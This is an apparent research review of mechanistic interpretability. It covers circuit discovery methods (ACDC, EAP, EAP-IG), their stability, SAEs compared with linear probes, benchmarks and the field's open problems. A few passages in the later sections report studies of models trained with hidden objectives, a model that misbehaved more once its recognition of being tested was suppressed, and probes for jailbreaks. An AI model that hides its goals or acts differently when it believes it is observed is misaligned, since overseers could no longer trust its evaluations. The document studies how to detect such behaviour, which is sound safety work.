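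Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, turns this kind of test into a general procedure. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a second, simpler graph and maps each of its nodes to parts of the model. If the hypothesis is right, certain activations can be exchanged without changing the model's behaviour. For example, in a model that adds two-digit numbers, replacing the activations of every component outside the supposed addition pathway should not change the answer. If it does, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. This is stricter than checking each head separately because it tests the whole explanation at once.

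### Evaluating the circuit

Rai and colleagues list three criteria for a finished circuit, all from the IOI study. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the circuit's when every node outside it is set to its mean.

**Faithfulness** asks whether |F(M) − F(C)| is small. Here it was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's performance.

**Completeness** asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. If a model has two parallel mechanisms and either is enough, a circuit with one of them is faithful but incomplete. The test is to remove the same set of nodes K from both the circuit and the full model and compare what remains:

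|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

This score should be small for every possible K. There are too many sets to try them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit passed. It failed the hardest version of the test, in which they searched for sets that maximize the score and found some that reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

**Minimality** means that every node in the circuit is needed. For each node, there should be some set K of other nodes such that, once K is removed, also removing the node changes the circuit's performance. Every node passed, though removing some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

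Rai and colleagues describe the completeness test as a comparison under random ablations. A beginner who followed that description would have declared the IOI circuit complete. The test's adversarial search revealed that the circuit was incomplete, so the procedure should include it.

Faithfulness alone is even weaker evidence. A cut-down version of the circuit, without the backup or negative name movers, scored better than the full circuit, with a gap of 0.1 rather than 0.46.

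A circuit is also somewhat more credible if it predicts the model's mistakes. If the model rules out "John" because that name is repeated, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect (0.4%). They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

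### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC starts at the output and moves backwards through the graph. It patches each edge in turn and deletes the edge if the patch changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit.

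GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges by the count of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, so testing them one by one is slow, and larger models have more edges and slower runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

(z′ − z) · g

where z and z′ are u's outputs in the clean and corrupted runs, and g is the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss changes as v's input changes. (The loss here is just the chosen metric with its sign reversed.) The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many edges there are.

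The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same between the clean activation and the corrupted one. Suppose the model's score rises with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the clean value is 4 and the corrupted value is 0, patching lowers the score. But the slope at 4 is zero, so EAP estimates an effect of zero.

Hanna and colleagues' EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. With five points in this example (0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4), the slope is 1 at the first and zero at the rest, so the average is 0.2. The estimated change is −4 × 0.2 = −0.8, much closer to the true value of −1. In a real model, the method blends the token embeddings of the two prompts rather than the activation.

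Rai and colleagues compare these methods in a table that needs correcting. It lists "computationally efficient" as an advantage of ACDC and "computationally expensive" as its limitation. Both can be true, since ACDC saves human effort but needs far more computation than EAP, but the table doesn't explain this. For EAP-IG, it lists no limitation at all. A more useful comparison would be:

| Method | Computation | Main weakness |
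|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge | At least one run per edge for each pair of prompts | Too slow for large models |
| ACDC | Repeated runs as it tests edges | Still slow; the circuit depends on the threshold |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair | Misses effects where the slope is flat |
| EAP-IG | In theory about five times EAP's cost, with five points | Still an estimate; the circuit can change with the data and settings |

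The table also calls EAP less faithful than ACDC, but Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that EAP was better on average at recovering known circuits. Hanna and colleagues showed that recovering known circuits is not the same as being faithful. EAP and EAP-IG circuits both overlapped heavily with known circuits, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful on many of the six tasks they studied. Exact activation patching sometimes did better than both.

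EAP-IG is a sensible default, and the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) recommends it as one. But it needs a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out, and such a prompt is hard to write for many behaviours outside the standard tasks.

### How stable are the results?

A bigger problem is that the method can return a different circuit when little has changed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using IOI and two other standard tasks. They made 100 new datasets by randomly sampling examples from the original with replacement, then used each one to search for a circuit.

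They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average of 0.80.

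Changing the settings could affect the circuit much more. On the task of predicting a later year, two EAP-IG configurations produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges for the instruction-tuned Llama model. The circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet each agreed with the full model on about 80% of prompts, so this measure of faithfulness gave no reason to prefer either.

Some of this instability has causes other than EAP-IG. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges exactly in GPT-2 Small, an edge's effect still varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. EAP increased this variation, often pushing the standard deviation above the mean. Some of the circuits were also poor, so it is hardly surprising that they changed with the settings. Those for IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full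 model on at least 69% of prompts.

Still, the empty cell in the survey's table is wrong. A beginner using EAP-IG should rerun it on resampled data and with other reasonable settings, and trust mainly the edges that recur across runs.

### Do features and circuits recur?

To compare the neurons of two models that differ in size, training data or random starting weights, researchers run both on the same text and record every neuron's activation at each token. They then match each neuron in one model to the neuron in the other whose activations correlate most strongly with its own. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match may have a high correlation by chance, so they also need a baseline.

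In 2024, Wes Gurnee and others used this method on GPT-2 models they had trained from different random seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons were universal. Rai and colleagues suggest that polysemantic neurons may have hidden some of the universal features. They also cite work by Lan and colleagues, among others, that found much greater similarity among SAE features, even across different architectures and sizes, which fits this suggestion. But SAEs can produce plausible features from networks with random weights, as the previous section described, so a convincing comparison would have to show that trained models resemble each other more than untrained ones do.

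Circuits are harder to compare across models because head 9 of layer 9 in one model has no natural counterpart in another. Researchers therefore compare what the heads do, so the result depends on how well they have explained each head.

Researchers have found induction heads, duplicate token heads and "successor" heads (which, for example, take "Monday" to "Tuesday") in several models. Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 uses some of the same heads for IOI and for a task about the colours of objects. Curt Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that the heads for IOI and for predicting later years emerge after a similar amount of training in models of different sizes.

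Whole circuits are less consistent. Zhong and colleagues trained models from different starting weights on modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face (9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock), and found that the models could learn qualitatively different circuits. Chughtai and colleagues found something similar for a more general family of mathematical operations. Even GPT-2 Medium, the next size up from GPT-2 Small, may do IOI differently. In a preliminary look, Wang and colleagues found that a small set of heads directly affected its output, as in GPT-2 Small, but not all of them attended to the two names.

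On this evidence, a beginner can expect to find familiar types of head in a new model, but shouldn't assume that they fit together in the same way. Differences between models are also hard to interpret because circuit searches are unstable. If a search finds different circuits in one model when the data is resampled, it could also find different circuits in two models that work identically. Rai and colleagues' procedure for universality studies has no step for measuring this variation. Researchers should first measure how much the circuit varies within each model, then check whether the difference between models is larger.

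## The gaps the authors name, and what later work shows

Unstable circuits make it unclear how far we can rely on interpretability in practice. Rai and colleagues discuss this near the end of the survey, where they list the field's applications and then its weaknesses. Later work supports most of their criticisms, though sometimes for different reasons.

### Applications and simple baselines

Rai and colleagues credit the field with several uses. Kevin Meng and colleagues used activation patching to find where a model stores a fact, such as the Space Needle's location, and edited only those parameters so that the model answered "Paris" instead of "Seattle". Mor Geva and colleagues steered a model away from toxic text by switching on feed-forward neurons that promote safe words. Others found directions in activations that track truthfulness, refusal or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around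 safety training), and developers could monitor these directions. In SHIFT, a method by Samuel Marks and colleagues, a person inspects the SAE features that a classifier relies on and removes the irrelevant ones, such as gender features in a classifier of people's professions.

Rai and colleagues conclude that most studies apply their findings only to toy tasks, without rigorous comparison with other methods. They add that circuit studies mostly pick simple behaviours. Critics call this choice "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

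*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made the missing comparison for 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. To test steering, the researchers gave the models ordinary instructions while pushing them towards a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes it zero. To test detection, they measured how often a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it (AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5).

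| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its automatic label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

Prompting here means telling the model to include the concept or, for detection, asking another language model whether the concept is present. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

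Poor labels explain most of the SAEs' trouble with detection, since using labelled examples to choose the feature raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Choosing features this way did not improve steering, however. The detection test is also fairly easy, because counting words does almost as well without looking inside the model.

Rai and colleagues use steering to check whether a feature is real. The linear probe, however, was among the best methods for detecting concepts and one of the worst for steering. A real feature could therefore fail their check, because the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for producing it.

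Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also suspected that labels caused the poor steering. They relabelled SAE features in the larger Gemma model by matching them to the tags on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums. Steering then came close to the LoRA score for several forums but still fell short of prompting. Their test favours SAEs more than the original did, because they kept only the 50 best-matching pairs of feature and label. A developer usually needs one particular concept, which the SAE may not represent well. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

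For monitoring, the natural alternative to SAEs is an ordinary probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets with questions such as whether a headline had made the front page. They simulated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data and then uses it on new examples. Adding SAE-based probes to the practitioner's five ordinary methods slightly lowered the average score, even though the practitioner would have picked an SAE-based probe for 14 of the datasets.

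Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help when examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. On average, they found no benefit in those conditions either. When the test examples differed from the training examples, such as when they were in another language, the SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression.

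Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in March 2025 on detecting users with harmful intent, a task closer to safety work. They trained probes on prompts with some jailbreaks and tested them on prompts with different ones. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks, and fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given only the SAE's reconstruction, which suggests that the SAE discards relevant information.

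After this, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. It did find SAEs helpful for debugging data. It used them to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end, that a probe could have used as a shortcut. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in their own datasets with simpler methods.

These results support the complaint about missing baselines, but they count against SAEs more than against interpretability. Linear probes use a model's activations too, and Rai and colleagues recommend them for this kind of targeted question. The tests also favoured probes, since each began with a known concept and labelled examples, while the main reason to train an SAE is to find things nobody thought to look for.

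An audit is a fairer test of that. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers described an auditing game in which they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had neither, failed. SAEs were among the tools that helped, but semantic search of the training data was a good baseline here too.

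Anthropic has also used a model's internals in a real audit. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers suppressed representations linked to recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios. Prompting probably can't replace this method, because telling a model that it isn't being tested may well make it more likely to treat the situation as a test.

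### Benchmarks

Rai and colleagues also complain that the field has no agreed way to measure success. With no right answers to check against, researchers tend to make up their own scores. The review covers two attempts at a standard. RAVEL tests whether a method can change one attribute of a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. Tracr turns readable programs into transformers, so researchers know the right answer in advance. Rai and colleagues judge both insufficient but give a specific reason only for Tracr, which is that results on artificial transformers may not carry over to trained ones.

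Rai and colleagues' discussion of what is missing was already out of date when they published it. It leaves out MIB and SAEBench, two larger benchmarks from 2025 that they describe a few pages earlier.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared circuit-finding methods on four ordinary models and on one model trained to contain a known circuit. They score a circuit C by

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

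where m is a logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1. Because the result depends on how many edges one allows, they calculate f for a range of sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and summarise the curve in two ways. The area under it rewards circuits that perform well. The area between the curve and 1 penalises any departure from the full model, so lower is better.

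The two scores can conflict. The indirect object circuit contains heads that work against the right answer, and leaving them out might raise f to 1.2. That would improve the first score but count as an error of 0.2 in the second.

EAP-IG did best on average, as Rai and colleagues report. The benchmark also gives some evidence for their worry about artificial models. On the model with the known circuit, the standard version of EAP-IG scored 0.71 (AUROC) at picking out the true edges. So did information flow routes, a non-causal method that compares what one component writes with what another reads. But on the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better) was 0.03 for EAP-IG and 0.42 for information flow routes. The two scores measure different things, but the test on the known circuit alone would have made the methods look equally good.

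Mueller and colleagues also tested whether methods could find a specific variable in a model's activations. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by storing whether to carry a one. If a researcher replaces the activations that store the carry with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. In Gemma 2, no method did better than chance at finding the carry variable.

They had more success with multiple-choice questions about colours, where the variable was the position of the right answer. Average accuracy in Gemma 2 was 77% for distributed alignment search, 63% for selected coordinates of the activation itself, and 51% for selected SAE features.

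Rai and colleagues wrongly cite the poor SAE result as a finding about open-ended study. Mueller and colleagues used the known variable to select the SAE features, so the test was targeted. The result also doesn't show that single coordinates of the residual stream are meaningful, because the method could select many coordinates at once.

Few researchers have taken up the benchmark so far. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports entries from only four teams. One team resampled the data and dropped edges whose effect changed sign, which is close to the check needed for unstable circuits. Its circuits matched the full model slightly better than EAP-IG's in a few cases, but much worse on the colour questions in Llama 3.1 (0.45 against 0.14). The tasks are also still simple. Apart from grade-school science questions, the circuit track covers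 only name completion, two-digit arithmetic and the colours of objects, so the streetlight complaint still applies.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark specifically for SAEs, and it scored more than 200 of them on eight measures. Matryoshka SAEs looked slightly worse on the usual comparison, reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but did best on five of the eight measures, especially those that test whether an SAE keeps concepts separate. Rai and colleagues repeat this finding without reservation.

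Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures used to evaluate sparse autoencoders and advised against using two of them, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR). TPP removes the features most important to one class, such as a profession, and checks that classifiers for other classes still work. SCR, which Karvonen and colleagues based on SHIFT, removes the features behind a misleading clue and checks whether a biased classifier improves.

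Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. With 50 features removed, TPP averaged 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021. At that level of noise, two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by about 0.083, nearly as much as the average score, for the difference to be reliable. With 500 features removed, both TPP and SCR fell as training went on, which would suggest that training makes an SAE worse.

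Matryoshka SAEs also led on measures that did better in the audit, such as RAVEL and sparse probing, so their advantage is probably real. Small improvements are harder to detect. When Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, only seven of 34 scores could distinguish them with any confidence, and four of those were basic reconstruction measures. If a researcher runs the benchmark only once on similar SAEs, the one that scores best may well do so by chance.

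### Scale and human labour

Many techniques need too much computation for large models, and people have to read the results, which makes the work slow and subjective. Rai and colleagues recommend approximations that need less computation, such as attribution patching, and AI systems that propose hypotheses under human oversight. Computation limited Mueller and colleagues, who could run exact edge patching only on their two smallest standard models.

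In March 2025, Anthropic published attribution graphs for a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a more interpretable substitute for the model's feed-forward sublayers and traced how features led to a particular output. They found, for example, that the model had chosen a rhyming word before it wrote the line. But they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and understanding the graph for even a short prompt took a few hours. Each graph also covers only one prompt, while the circuits in the survey are meant to explain a behaviour across many.

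Automation has gone furthest in labelling, where systems such as NeuronScope use several AI agents. Smith and colleagues warn that the usual score for such labels can mislead. The score is an average over randomly chosen SAE units, so a few uninterpretable units that fire very often hardly affect it. They explored giving more weight to units that fire more often.

Whole investigations are harder to automate. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers had an AI agent play their auditing game, in which the player tries to find a model's hidden objective. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many runs. This approach is too unreliable to replace human auditors, but it can produce hypotheses for them to check, which is what Rai and colleagues asked for.

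Automation also weakens the case for SAEs, whose great advantage was that they needed no labelled data. Someone still has to think of the concepts, but Wu and colleagues had a language model write their training examples for less than $0.00006 each. At 144 examples per concept, that comes to under a cent per concept, or less than $140 for 16,000 concepts.

### From features to propositions

Even a complete list of features might leave out what an auditor most wants to know. Rai and colleagues point out that finding a feature for "kill" doesn't show whether the model supports or opposes killing people. Like the philosopher David Chalmers, they want methods that recover whole propositions.

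Their main example is work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt on how models keep track of which facts belong to which person. If a text says that Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, a model needs active features for Alice, Bob, Paris and Bangkok, and it also has to connect Alice to Paris and Bob to Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt found vectors in the activations that make these connections. With Stuart Russell, they later used the vectors to build probes that read simple propositions from a model. The propositions often stayed correct when an attack had made the model's answers wrong.

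In the DeepMind experiment, some of the harmless prompts contained a harmful request word for word but asked only for something like a count of its words. A detector for dangerous vocabulary would fail on these, yet the linear probe was nearly perfect, so a simple probe can pick up more than the topic of a text. But the probe detected the user's intent, and Smith and colleagues knew the right answer for every prompt. A model's own attitude is much harder to study because nobody has reliable labels for it.

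### Explanations for people

The last gap Rai and colleagues name is that hardly anyone has tested mechanistic explanations with people who work with AI systems. They note that older explanations, which highlight the most important words in the input, mostly failed to help these people. Teams of people and AI often did worse with them than the AI did alone. A model's written reasoning can also misrepresent how it reached an answer. Rai and colleagues suggest mechanistic explanations could be the "most faithful" kind, because they rely mostly on causal techniques.

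The claim about faithfulness is hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. Rai and colleagues warn that probes and vocabulary projection give only correlational evidence, and that patching can put a model into states it would never normally reach. Even a sound causal experiment shows only that a component matters, and the description people read of that component can still be wrong.

Rai and colleagues' best evidence that mechanistic explanations help people is SHIFT, in which human judgments about features made a profession classifier less biased. But deleting gendered words also does well on the same task, so SHIFT's success is weak evidence for the value of looking inside the model. Anthropic's auditing game is closer to what Rai and colleagues want, because human teams had to reach a conclusion about a model they didn't understand. However, the teams that could see the internals also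 had the training data, so we can't tell which of the two helped. A better experiment would give every team the same data and vary only the interpretability tools.

### Compared with Sharkey and colleagues

In their 2025 review of the field's open problems, Sharkey and colleagues share most of these priorities, including better validation, more automation and uses that perform well against other methods. They put less emphasis than Rai and colleagues on teamwork between people and AI, and they also discuss policy and governance, which Rai and colleagues do not list.

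More importantly, the two groups differ on how fundamental the technical problems are. Rai and colleagues mostly ask for techniques that need fewer resources, are more automatic and are easier to combine. Sharkey and colleagues also doubt that current methods divide networks into the right parts, and they discuss the flaws of SAEs at length. Later evidence fits their view better, because an SAE that needed fewer resources would still have done worse than a linear probe in the DeepMind test.
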